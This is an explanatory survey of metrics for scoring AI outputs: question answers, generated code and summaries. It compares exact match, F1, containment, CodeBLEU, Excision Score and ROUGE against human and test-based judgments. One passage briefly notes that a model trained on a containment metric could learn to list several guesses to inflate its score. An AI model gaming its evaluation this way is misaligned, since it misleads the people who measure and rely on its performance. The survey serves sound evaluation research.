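| Edward Hopper painted it in 1942 | yes | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Hopper | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Edward Weston | no | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
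| Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper | no | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Edward Hopper or Norman Rockwell | undecided | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

Exact match's only errors here are rejections of correct answers. Containment and recall accept the correct full sentence but also accept the output that names Hopper only to rule him out. F1 makes both kinds of error and scores the output that rules out Hopper above the correct sentence.

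*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* measured these tendencies on 1,200 answers from its four models, of which annotators accepted 961:

| Metric | Average score of right answers | Average score of wrong answers | Spearman correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Token F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
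| Word recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Exact match rejected 78% of the right answers and accepted one of the 239 wrong ones. Containment had a correlation of 0.53, which was higher than F1's and lower than recall's. Recall probably did better because it gives some credit for part of a name.

The choice between these metrics can change which model ranks first. On Natural Questions, the same study compared GPT-3.5 with FiD, a much smaller model trained for the task. FiD led by 46.6 to 1.4 on exact match and by 53.9 to 16.2 on F1, but GPT-3.5 led by 58.0 to 54.5 on recall. The human labels support recall as a measure of individual answers, so FiD's large lead on exact match means very little. GPT-3.5's small lead on recall isn't conclusive either, because its answers are longer.

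Containment rejects right answers far more often than it accepts wrong ones. By Wang and colleagues' figures for Natural Questions, it rejected 20% to 24% of each language model's right answers and accepted roughly 1% to 9% of the wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it rejected only about 10% of the right answers, probably because TriviaQA lists many alternative names for each answer.

These low rates of false acceptance come from models that usually gave one answer. Suppose a model's first guess is right 50% of the time, and one of its next two guesses is right another 30% of the time. If it lists all three, its containment score rises from 50% to 80%, though its guesses are no better. F1 would fall from 0.50 to about 0.40 if every guess is a two-word name and the wrong ones share no words with the reference. Containment is therefore a poor choice for comparing a method that lists several guesses with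 one that doesn't, or for training a model, which could learn to list several guesses.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) uses containment as its main metric. Tran matches whole words and accepts containment in either direction, so an output that is only part of the reference also passes. If the reference were "Edward Hopper", "Hopper" would pass, but so would "Edward". To catch answers that mention the reference only to reject it, Tran had a language model read one model's long answers in full and searched the other models' answers for negations.

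### Choosing a metric for each type of answer

For names, whole-word containment with a list of aliases is a reasonable default. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) uses whole-word containment because the models it tests rarely give the short answer alone. The aliases should include initials, former names and the surname alone if it could mean only one person. A person should read any output that contains a negation, an "or" or a second name. String overlap can work well for names, and *CUS-QA* (2025) attributes its high agreement with human judges on text questions to the many named entities in the answers.

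A program can compare dates by converting both strings to a year, month and day and checking each part. This accepts "March 12, 1998" for "12 March 1998" and rejects "13 March 1998", which token F1 and edit similarity can't do reliably. The evaluator must decide how much precision each question needs. "July 4, 1960" should match "1960" if the question asks only for the year, but an answer of "1960" should fail if it asks for the day. The prompt should also specify a date format, since "03/04/2010" means March 4 in some countries and April 3 in others.

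For numeric answers, the program should turn number words into digits, remove units that the question already specifies, and compare the values. Counts should match exactly, but measurements need a stated tolerance, such as 1%, which would accept 3.99 for 3.97. The scoring rules should also cover vague answers. In the study by Risch and colleagues, annotators gave "tens of thousands" half credit where the reference was "40,000".

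Overlap metrics are especially misleading when the correct answer is a number inside a sentence. In *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018) use the example of a question about how long the Qin dynasty took to unify China. An answer that included the correct figure of ten years scored 0.45 on ROUGE-L, while a shorter answer that left it out scored 0.53.

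List answers need precision and recall over items instead of words. If the reference has four items and the output has three of them plus two wrong ones, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. Each item can be matched by the rule for its type. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), which scores clauses extracted from contracts, uses a convention that counts the references found, so several outputs can match one reference and one output can match several. Repeated items then carry no penalty, so a program should remove duplicates if repetition matters. If a question asks for any one example, its references are alternatives and a single match is enough.

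For yes-or-no questions, only the verdict needs to be scored. One answer in Yang and colleagues' paper is "The radiation of wireless routers has an impact on people". Replacing "an" with "no" gives the opposite answer, yet the token F1 between the two is 0.94. Yang and colleagues proposed adding a bonus to ROUGE-L for the right verdict, but this raised its correlation with human scores on such questions only from 0.49 to 0.54. A simpler method is to ask the model to begin with "yes" or "no" and score that word by exact match. *M³Exam* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI assistants, also does not use token F1 for its judgement questions. The share of the more common reference answer should be reported with the score, because a model that always answers "yes" scores 70% when 70% of the references are "yes".

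## Scoring generated code

An evaluator can check generated code by running it on tests. Many evaluations instead compare the program's text with a reference, which requires neither tests nor a sandbox. The two methods often disagree, because a one-character change can reverse what a program does, and two programs with hardly a line in common can do the same job.

### Similar text, different behaviour

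Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, illustrate this with three versions of a Python function for recognising palindromes, which are texts that read the same in both directions. The first version is:

```python
def is_palindrome(text: str) -> bool:
    for i in range(len(text)):
        if text[i] != text[len(text) - 1 - i]:
            return False
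    return True
```

The first version compares each character with the one in the mirror-image position and returns False at the first mismatch. The second version uses `==` (equal) instead of `!=` (not equal), so it returns False at the first match. The third replaces the loop with a single line, `return input_str == input_str[::-1]`, which compares the text with its reversal.

Dristi and Dwyer measure the surface similarity of two programs by averaging their edit similarity and the similarity of their syntax trees, which record how a program's statements and expressions nest. Functional similarity is the share of inputs for which both programs give the same output.

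| Pair | Surface similarity | Functional similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with `!=` and loop with `==` | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Loop with `!=` and reversal | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Strictly speaking, the 0.00 is too low. Both loops return False for "cat", the first because "c" and "t" differ and the second because the middle letter matches itself. But the loop with `==` is useless because it rejects every non-empty palindrome, and a metric based on surface similarity would still score it above the reversal.

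Exact match would reject the broken loop, but it also rejects nearly all working code. In *Excision Score*, Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to repair buggy programs. Of the repairs, 45% passed the tests but only 2% were identical to the reference, so exact match would have rejected about 95% of the working repairs.

### Tests and pass@k

A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem. Since a model can write different code each time, researchers often generate several samples per problem and report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k samples passes. If a model generates n samples for a problem and c of them pass, then:

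pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of k-sample sets that contain no working program. When two of five samples pass, for example, pass@1 is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. Only one of the ten possible sets of three has only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The final score is the average over all problems.

The same outputs can score 0.4 or 0.9 depending on k, so a pass rate means little unless the paper states k. With k = 1, the score is the share of samples that pass. Dibia and colleagues chose k = 1 because a programmer usually sees one suggestion at a time.

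Passing the tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. Dristi and Dwyer count an average of 7.7 tests per problem in HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 hand-written Python problems, and three in MBPP, another common set. The broken palindrome function would pass a test on "cat" and any number of tests on ordinary words with an odd number of letters. A pass rate can also be too low if a test is wrong or requires something the problem didn't ask for. Still, a failed test usually points to a real fault in the program, whereas a low similarity score may only mean that the model solved the problem another way.

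### CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU

Researchers have tried to adapt string metrics to code. CodeBLEU, from 2020, is a weighted average of four scores:

- ordinary BLEU
- a match of word sequences that gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords, such as "return"
- the overlap between the two syntax trees
- the overlap in data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others

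Dristi and Dwyer found 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU for evaluation, more than used any of the other three code metrics they examined. The components CodeBLEU adds to BLEU don't help with the palindromes, because changing `!=` to `==` doesn't change the data flow and barely alters the syntax tree.

Any two Python programs are likely to share sequences such as "for i in range(", which raises the BLEU score of unrelated code. CrystalBLEU ignores the sequences that occur most often in the language and computes BLEU on the rest.

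Dristi and Dwyer tested these metrics on 1,000 pairs of slow and fast programs that do the same thing. A metric of behaviour would give every pair the same score, but the scores rose with surface similarity, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87 for CodeBLEU and 0.59 for CrystalBLEU. Some correlation was inevitable, since CodeBLEU itself compares word sequences and syntax trees. The correlations don't measure how often this dependence on surface similarity leads to a wrong verdict.

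A second experiment is more informative. Dristi and Dwyer compared the scores of equivalent programs with those of two kinds of non-equivalent pairs. One kind combined solutions to different problems. The other combined a program with a near-copy containing a small change, and they kept only near-copies whose output differed from the original's on every test input. These are the average scores:

| Metric | Equivalent programs | Solutions to different problems | Near-copies that behave differently |
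|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

CodeBERTScore is a version of BERTScore that uses a language model trained on code, and CodeScore is a model trained to predict the results of running code. CrystalBLEU works as intended, scoring equivalent programs about eight times as high as unrelated ones. But all four metrics, including the two that rely on language models, give their highest scores to the broken near-copies.

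Dristi and Dwyer built LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie"), a benchmark of 3,117 Python pairs like these. In 465 pairs, one program is a faster rewrite of the other, and in the other 2,652, it is a near-copy with a small change. CodeBLEU's average distance from the true functional similarity rose from 0.27 on 854 pairs from an earlier test set to 0.80 on LoCaL, and CodeScore's rose from 0.08 to 0.75.

LoCaL is deliberately hard, so an ordinary evaluation is unlikely to produce an error of 0.80. By Dristi and Dwyer's cut-offs, none of the 854 earlier pairs looked nearly identical but behaved differently, while 7% looked different but behaved alike. When a model writes a function from scratch, a string metric is therefore more likely to underrate a correct solution that looks different from the reference than to overrate a near-copy that behaves differently. Near-copies are a much greater danger when the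 model edits existing code.

### Agreement with programmers

If a metric misjudges individual programs, it might still rank models correctly on average. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, tested this with code from five models for 472 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Most of the questions need only one line of Python. Programmers (12 or 16 of them, since the paper gives both numbers) graded the answers from 0 for irrelevant to 4 for a full solution, without knowing which model had written them. Each answer received about 4.5 grades. Here are the average scores, with the grades converted to a scale of 100:

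| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | chrF | CodeBLEU | Programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 12.4 | 36.5 | 17.5 | 31.0 | 8.7 |
| TranX | 28.6 | 49.2 | 28.3 | 33.0 | 26.7 |
| TranX, more training data | 31.5 | 51.5 | 31.1 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| TranX, more data and reranking | 33.1 | 52.8 | 32.7 | 34.3 | 40.1 |
| Codex | 33.0 | 56.5 | 42.8 | 46.6 | 59.9 |

BLEU ties the last two models, although the programmers rated Codex almost 20 points higher. The other metrics here put all five models in the right order, but the CodeBLEU scores of the three TranX models are within 1.3 points of each other, too close to separate them statistically, while the programmers' ratings of those three span 13 points.

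BLEU can overrate bad code. In one example, the task was to join the strings 'a', 'b' and 'c'. The baseline model wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which creates a set instead of joining the strings and has 'b' in place of 'c', yet its BLEU score was 48 out of 100.

Five models form only ten pairs, which isn't enough to estimate how often a metric misleads. Evtikhiev and Sokolov therefore created about 80 artificial models. They took a real model's answers and replaced between 1% and 30% of them with better or worse answers from the other models. For more than 3,000 pairs, they checked whether the metric and the programmers agreed on which model was significantly better, if either was. These are the shares of pairs on which they disagreed:

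| Metric | Gap of 2–5 points | Gap of 5–10 points | Gap over 10 points | No significant gap | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 16.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 64.7% | 8.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 12.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 72.0% | 10.7% |
| CodeBLEU | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% | 80.9% | 16.5% |
| BLEU | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.6% | 85.5% | 18.0% |

Evtikhiev and Sokolov conclude that a score gap of less than five points can't show that one model is better, whichever metric is used. BLEU was still wrong for about one pair in eight when the gap was between five and ten points. A tie is even less informative, because the programmers found a significant difference between two models in 65% of the cases where chrF scores showed none.

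chrF did best overall, and CodeBLEU, which was designed for code, did barely better than BLEU. One-line programs may be too short for syntax trees and data flow to add much. But CodeBLEU also disagreed with the programmers more often than chrF did on the study's other dataset, which consists of longer Python classes describing cards in the game Hearthstone.

The five-point threshold shouldn't be applied to other datasets. A point means different things on different metrics, since the five models' scores span 25 points on chrF and 16 on CodeBLEU. For the Hearthstone classes, a two-point gap was enough for most metrics, but BLEU's results didn't match the programmers' judgments on 27% of pairs even when the gap was over four points. That dataset had only two real models and 66 test problems, so its figures are less reliable. For both datasets, the programmers judged the code by reading it,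 so some may have missed bugs that a test would have caught.

### The shared-context problem

A model that edits a file copies most of its output from the input. Suppose the file has 2,000 characters and the correct fix changes 20 of them. If the model returns the file unchanged, its output is at most 20 edits away from the reference, so its edit similarity is at least 0.99. If the file had 20,000 characters and the fix still changed 20, the unchanged file would score at least 0.999.

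Gruzinov and colleagues show that BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and chrF all approach 1 as the unchanged part of a document grows, whatever the model did to the rest. They cite a 2022 benchmark by Logan and colleagues in which models had to update the facts in a text. A baseline that copied its input unchanged scored 77.4 on ROUGE.

Their alternative, Excision Score, uses three texts: the original, the reference edit and the model's edit. It first finds the longest sequence of words or symbols that all three have in common, and removes it from each. What remains is mostly the text that at least one of the edits changed. It then compares the remains using SARI, a metric for simplified text, which averages three scores:

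SARI = (F1 of added n-grams + F1 of kept n-grams + precision of deleted n-grams) / 3

SARI alone takes the original into account, but a model that changes nothing can still score up to a third of the maximum for the text it kept. Removing the shared text before applying SARI reduces that model's score to 0. Comparing the two edits directly after this removal would be simpler, but it would give no credit when both edits correctly delete the same line.

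To test the score, Gruzinov and colleagues collected three attempts from each of nine models at 984 buggy programs in six languages, a benchmark called HumanEvalFix. The reference fixes change about 5% of the code on average. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each metric and the test result, which was 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. They also repeated the calculation after adding the same 2,000 to 3,000 random characters to the start of all three texts. The table gives 95% confidence intervals:

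| Metric | Original programs | With extra shared text |
|---|---|---|
| Excision Score | 0.636–0.651 | unchanged |
| SARI | 0.564–0.580 | 0.541–0.558 |
| BLEU | 0.505–0.520 | 0.439–0.451 |
| Edit similarity | 0.505–0.520 | 0.391–0.403 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.494–0.510 | 0.457–0.471 |
| chrF | 0.480–0.494 | 0.431–0.444 |

The random characters don't affect whether a repair works, but they lowered edit similarity's correlation by more than 0.1. Rescaling the scores so that the worst repair gets 0 and the best gets 1 wouldn't help, because linear rescaling doesn't change a Pearson correlation.

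Excision Score's advantage depends on the size of the edits. On CanItEdit, a second set of editing tasks in which the reference changes about 21% of the code, the metrics didn't differ significantly. A correlation of 0.64 accounts for only about 41% of the variation in test results, so even the best of these scores can't replace running the code.

chrF came last among the metrics in this table, though it had agreed best with the programmers in the Stack Overflow study. There is no fixed order of merit that holds for all coding tasks. Whichever metric researchers use for edits, they can guard against the worst misreadings by also scoring the unedited input. If it gets 0.97, a model's 0.98 is nothing to boast about.

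### Disagreements between recent models

In code completion, the model writes only a missing passage, and the metric usually compares only that passage with the reference. This avoids most of the shared-context problem, but similarity scores and test results can still rank models differently.

Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026), in *DevBench*, tested nine models, the newest from April 2026, on 1,800 completion tasks in six programming languages. They generated five samples per task and scored them with hidden tests and with token cosine similarity, a measure of overlap between the tokens of the output and the reference. The similarity figures below are averages over the six languages:

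| Model | pass@1 (rank) | Token similarity (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% (1) | 0.580 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% (2) | 0.693 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% (3) | 0.533 (5) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% (4) | 0.685 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.6% (5) | 0.443 (6) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% (6) | 0.587 (3) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 28.2% (7) | 0.430 (7) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 27.1% (8) | 0.368 (9) |
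| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.0% (9) | 0.370 (8) |

The Spearman correlation between the similarity and test rankings is 0.75, so token similarity broadly separates strong models from weak ones. It is much less useful for distinguishing models near the top. DeepSeek clearly leads in similarity but ties with GPT-5.5 on the tests. Llama's code is far more similar to the reference than GPT-5.5's, but it passes fewer tests.

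Mistral's average similarity includes a zero for C#, and none of its first lines in that language matched the reference. These scores suggest that the evaluation got no usable C# code from the model. Its similarity averages 0.70 over the other five languages, close to DeepSeek's 0.71.

The disagreement between similarity and test results also varies by type of task. When the task was to continue a pattern in the surrounding code, DeepSeek beat GPT-5.5 on both similarity (0.78 to 0.56) and tests (60.4% to 48.8%). When the task was to complete complicated syntax, DeepSeek's code was again slightly more similar to the reference (0.71 to 0.67), but it passed only 32.4% of the time, against 51.4% for GPT-5.5. Kumarappan and colleagues attribute this to memorised patterns, and they confirmed by reading the failures that DeepSeek often wrote code that was close to the reference but wrong.

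A shared house style could also help explain the high similarity, since an older DeepSeek model wrote a third of the reference completions. Kumarappan and colleagues found no sign that models did better on tasks from their own family, but they checked test results, not similarity. But house style can't be the whole explanation, because the rest of the references came from OpenAI and Anthropic models, and Llama and Mistral wrote none of them.

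Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge model, rated the completions for relevance and helpfulness. It scored Mistral and Llama highest, at 9.22 and 9.13 out of 10, and GPT-5.5 at 6.11. These ratings don't establish whether the code works, because code can look relevant and helpful and still fail.

*DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) provides another example, in which the scoring procedure itself distorts the comparison. Its 1,951 completion tasks are meant to lead a model to invent something, such as a software package that doesn't exist. In one task, the reference is `from PIL import Image, ImageFilter`, and the error it is meant to elicit is `from Pillow import Image, ImageFilter`. The package's name is Pillow, but Python programs import it as PIL, so the incorrect line stops the program. That line's edit similarity to the reference is 1 − 5/37, or 0.86.

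Here, pass@1 means only that the completed file compiles and runs without an error, which is an easier standard than a set of tests. These are the results for six of the 11 models:

| Model | Edit similarity | CodeBLEU | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0.625 | 0.360 | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 0.632 | 0.423 | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.625 | 0.472 | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.765 | 0.531 | 84.5% |
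| CodeLlama 7B | 0.695 | 0.463 | 71.1% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.596 | 0.445 | 19.3% |

The smallest Qwen model has the same edit similarity as one 14 times its size, although far fewer of its completions run. The small model often did not stop writing, so Erfanian and colleagues cut its outputs to the number of lines in the reference. They did the same for CodeLlama and StarCoder2, but not for the larger Qwen models. The 7B model also tended to write too much, and the surplus text lowered its score. Erfanian and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the small model's outputs inflated its edit similarity.

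The limit may also explain why CodeLlama 7B scores 0.07 higher than Qwen 7B on edit similarity, though their pass rates are the same. Comparing models on edit similarity makes sense only if they all get the same treatment. A limit based on the reference's length also uses information that a programmer using the model wouldn't have.

CodeBLEU produces a different error, ranking StarCoder2 7B above Qwen 1.5B although Qwen's completions run more than three times as often. StarCoder2 tends to keep writing past the end of the missing passage. A few extra symbols barely lower a similarity score, but they can stop the whole file from compiling.

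### When tests are costly or missing

Running code is often difficult. Erfanian and colleagues could use only about 5% of the files they collected from GitHub, because the others depended on more files from the same project. Gruzinov and colleagues cite one team that needed two days to evaluate about 300 repository-level tasks. Another team evaluated 500 in an hour, but used powerful hardware and specially prepared software environments. Both times include the time the models took to write the code. Generated code can also damage the machine that runs it, so it needs to run in an isolated environment.

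Test pass rates also won't show which of two weak models is closer to being useful if both fail nearly every problem. Evtikhiev and Sokolov give the example of removing the None values from a dictionary. One failed attempt filters the dictionary but has an extra bracket, and another just lists all the values. Both score 0, although the first is plainly the better start.

You can sometimes score code by running it even without hand-written tests. String metrics already require a reference program, so you can run that program and the model's on the same inputs and check whether the results match. Dristi and Dwyer labelled LoCaL this way, using 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs per pair of programs. The inputs have to be valid for the problem. If a function takes a sorted list and its length, for example, a random list with a random number would produce meaningless failures. Dristi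 and Dwyer had GPT-4 write the rules for valid inputs and then checked them by hand.

If the code can't run, a wide gap on a string metric is still some evidence that one model is better, as long as the metric covers only the text the model had to write and every model's output was cut the same way. Narrow gaps, like those on LongBench's code tasks, should count as ties.

### The effort of fixing code

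Tests measure whether code works, but a programmer may be happy with a suggestion that almost works. Dibia and colleagues studied this in 2022 with 49 experienced programmers and kept data from 46. The programmers saw HumanEval problems, each with the reference solution and one model's attempt. They rated how useful the attempt would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to fix.

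All but two of the 77 attempts that passed the tests were rated at least somewhat useful, and so were 90 of the 213 that failed (42%). One of those 90, a function for counting odd and even digits, only needed a call to `abs` to handle negative numbers.

Perceived value was almost the same thing as perceived ease of fixing, with a Pearson correlation of 0.94. Edit similarity ought to do well here, since it counts the changes needed to turn an attempt into the reference. It did worse than the tests:

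| Metric | Correlation with value | Correlation with ease of fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Edit similarity | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| BLEU | 0.36 | not given here |

A likely reason is that programmers look for the smallest change that makes the code work, rather than turning it into the reference. An attempt that already works needs no change, however different it looks from the reference.

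Edit similarity was still useful for the attempts that failed. Those with low similarity were mostly of little value, while those with high similarity varied widely. Dibia and colleagues therefore combined the two measures:

combined score = the smaller of 1 and (test result + edit similarity)

An attempt that passes gets 1, and one that fails gets its edit similarity. This score correlated with value at 0.70, higher than either measure alone. Dibia and colleagues picked about two thirds of the problems because the tests and edit similarity disagreed on the largest model's attempt, so a random sample could give different correlations. The programmers also estimated the repair effort without making the repairs.

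The combined score would give the broken palindrome function about 0.99. That is fair when a programmer spots the mistake, since fixing it takes one keystroke. But the function is useless to an automated agent that runs the code without review, so the pass rate alone is the better measure in that case.

Another way to measure usefulness is to see which suggestions programmers accept. Liu, Zhai and colleagues analysed 10,769 suggestions from a coding assistant at the telecoms company ZTE in *Structure-Aware Corpus Construction and User-Perception-Aligned Metrics* (2025). They reasoned that people read a suggestion from left to right and care most about whether it starts correctly. Their metric, longest common prefix, counts the characters that match the reference before the first difference.

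Suppose the programmer wants `total = sum(values)`. The suggestions `total = sum(items)` and `result = sum(values)` have almost the same edit similarity to it, 0.74 and 0.75, but only the first shares a prefix with it, of 12 characters. A programmer could accept the first and retype its ending, but would have to go back to the beginning to correct the second.

Liu and colleagues compared each metric's daily average with the share of suggestions that users accepted that day by pressing the Tab key:

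| Metric | Correlation with daily acceptance |
|---|---|
| Longest common prefix | 0.75 |
| Common prefix divided by reference length | 0.69 |
| Longest common subsequence | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.65 |
| Exact match | 0.65 |

The prefix metric has the highest correlation, but the study covers at most 53 days, and the paper doesn't test whether the differences between metrics could be due to chance. With 53 days, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.60 to 0.85.

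A more serious problem is that the reference was whatever the line contained when the user pressed Enter. Accepting a suggestion puts its text into that line, which makes the suggestion match the reference, particularly at the start. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if users accepted suggestions at random. A fairer test would use references that programmers wrote without seeing the suggestion, and check whether a matching prefix still predicts which suggestions other programmers accept.

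## Scoring summaries, translations and long answers

The more freedom a writer has, the less you can judge an output's quality by its overlap with one reference. A question such as "Who painted *Nighthawks*?" has one right answer, which people can word in a few ways. Longer texts leave the writer more freedom. A translator has to keep the content of the source, so good translations differ mainly in wording. Someone writing a summary also decides what to leave out, and someone explaining why most boats are white can choose among many relevant facts.

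Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, measured how much people differ in what they choose to include when summarising news. They had five people summarise each of 100 articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. On average, an article had about 17 sentences, of which at least one person relied on 5.4, but a majority agreed on only 0.6. When the summaries had to answer three given questions, a majority agreed on 1.4. A reference written without such questions is largely one person's choice of content, so a prompt that specifies what to cover makes the comparison fairer.

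### What word overlap misses

Kryściński and colleagues also checked 200 machine-written summaries and found factual errors in 60 of them. One article described a teacher tackling a student who had opened fire at a school. In the model's summary, the teacher opened fire. The table below uses a simplified version of that error, with this reference: "The student opened fire and the teacher tackled him. The shots were not fatal."

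| Output | True? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher opened fire and the student tackled him. The shots were not fatal. | no | 1.0 | 0.846 | 0.857 |
| The student opened fire and the teacher tackled him. The shots were fatal. | no | 0.963 | 0.880 | 0.963 |
| A teacher tackled a pupil who was shooting. Everyone survived. | yes | 0.167 | 0.091 | 0.167 |

Swapping the teacher and the student keeps all 14 words, so the ROUGE-1 score doesn't change. Deleting "not" makes the summary describe survivors as victims, but lowers ROUGE-1 by less than 0.04. The true summary shares only "teacher" and "tackled" with the reference and gets by far the lowest scores. A one-word error lowers the score even less in longer texts. An output that copied a 100-word reference except for one "not" would have a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.995.

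Much of the overlap between long texts comes from words that carry little content. In *Investigating Metric Diversity for Evaluating Long Document Summarisation*, Yang and Wan (2022) took reference summaries of scientific papers and kept only the stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). These stop-word texts scored 0.496 on ROUGE-1 F1 and 0.148 on ROUGE-2 F1, while the best of five summarisation systems scored 0.425 and 0.126.

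That string of stop words shows that a text with no information in it can outscore a real summary. Nobody could produce the string without seeing the reference, so it isn't a way to cheat. On SPICE, which extracts objects, attributes and relations from both texts and compares those, the stop words scored 0.006 and the best real system scored 0.162. ROUGE software often has an option to remove stop words before scoring, which would also deal with this case.

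### ROUGE against human ratings

ROUGE did fairly well on the summarisation systems of its time. Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, tested it on the 2004 edition of the main summarisation contest, where assessors had judged both the content and the language of the summaries. The 192 variants combine different n-gram lengths, a choice of precision, recall or F1, and settings such as stemming and stop-word removal.

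The Pearson correlation with the human assessments ranged from 0.293 for the worst variant to 0.786 for the best, which was ROUGE-2 precision with stemming and stop words removed. Without stemming or stop-word removal, ROUGE-2 F1 reached 0.747 and ROUGE-1 F1 only 0.637. BLEU, which was designed for translation, had a slightly higher correlation than all of them at 0.797, though many of the differences near the top were small. Graham then repeated a published comparison of summarisation systems using better variants and reached different conclusions about which systems were best.

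Results for later systems were much worse. Kryściński and colleagues collected summaries of 100 news articles from 13 systems, and five people rated each summary for relevance, factual consistency, fluency and coherence. Ten of the systems were abstractive, meaning that they write new sentences, and three were extractive, meaning that they copy sentences from the article. These are the ranges of correlation with the four ratings, across ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L:

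| Systems | Pearson, scores | Kendall, order of systems |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.03–0.08 | 0.27–0.31 |
| Abstractive | 0.01–0.07 | 0.28–0.32 |
| Extractive | 0.09–0.17 | 0.42–0.49 |

Extra references didn't help. With ten per article instead of one, the Pearson correlations for all 13 systems fell to between 0.01 and 0.05.

These results differ from Graham's partly because the 13 systems were so similar. On the full test set, their ROUGE-1 scores all lay between 39.5 and 41.6, and five scored below a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article. Systems this similar would be hard to rank with any metric. The correlations are a good reason not to use ROUGE to grade individual summaries or rank similar systems, but they don't rule out using it to compare systems that differ widely.

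### Changing the metric and the test set

LongSumm, a contest in summarising scientific papers, ranked its entries by ROUGE alone on a single test set. Yang and Wan re-ran five of the systems on ten random test sets of 22 papers each and added other metrics. Here are the averages for five of the nine metrics, with ranks in brackets:

| System | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU | METEOR | SPICE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
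| BART | 0.185 (1) | 0.064 (4) | 0.141 (4) | 0.156 (3) | 0.830 (1) |
| SummaRuNNer | 0.177 (2) | 0.084 (1) | 0.151 (3) | 0.162 (1) | 0.823 (2) |
| BERTSum-Multi | 0.164 (3) | 0.076 (3) | 0.182 (1) | 0.157 (2) | 0.821 (3) |
| DGCNN | 0.161 (4) | 0.078 (2) | 0.161 (2) | 0.152 (4) | 0.815 (4) |
| Bigbird-Pegasus | 0.155 (5) | 0.029 (5) | 0.116 (5) | 0.111 (5) | 0.802 (5) |

Three different systems come first across the five metrics, and last place is the only position that is the same on all of them. The differences were statistically significant only on METEOR and BERTScore, which rank different systems first. The study collected no human ratings, so it can't show which metric is right.

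The ranking on ROUGE-L itself also changed. DGCNN led the three extractive systems in the published results but came last of them in the re-run. Bigbird-Pegasus had beaten BART, whose published ROUGE-L F1 was only 0.062. Yang and Wan suspect that the new test sets are partly responsible. BART's score varied by only about 0.01 across the ten test sets, so they can't fully explain its change. A difference in how the two teams ran the model is more likely.

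The metrics also ranked individual summaries differently. For each test set, Yang and Wan compared the five summaries that each metric scored highest. ROUGE-L and BERTScore shared 67% of their top five. ROUGE-L and BLEU shared 31%, compared with the 23% expected from picking five of the 22 at random.

### Summaries that people prefer

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that a gap of five or more ROUGE points was not a reliable sign of better summaries when some were written by a language model that simply followed instructions. Researchers had come to regard a gap of that size as reliable.

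They compared three models. BRIO had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on a news dataset's own reference summaries. T0 had learned many tasks from instructions, including summarising these datasets. GPT-3 received only an instruction to summarise the article in a given number of sentences. Three people compared the models' summaries of each of 200 recent articles, half from CNN and half from the BBC, and picked the best and the worst. Goyal and colleagues computed ROUGE separately, on 500 articles from each of several standard test sets:

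| Source | Model | Chosen as best | ROUGE-L on the standard test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 |
| CNN | BRIO | 36% | 31.4 |
| CNN | T0 | 8% | 28.5 |
| BBC | GPT-3 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BBC | BRIO | 20% | 41.0 |
| BBC | T0 | 30% | 35.8 |

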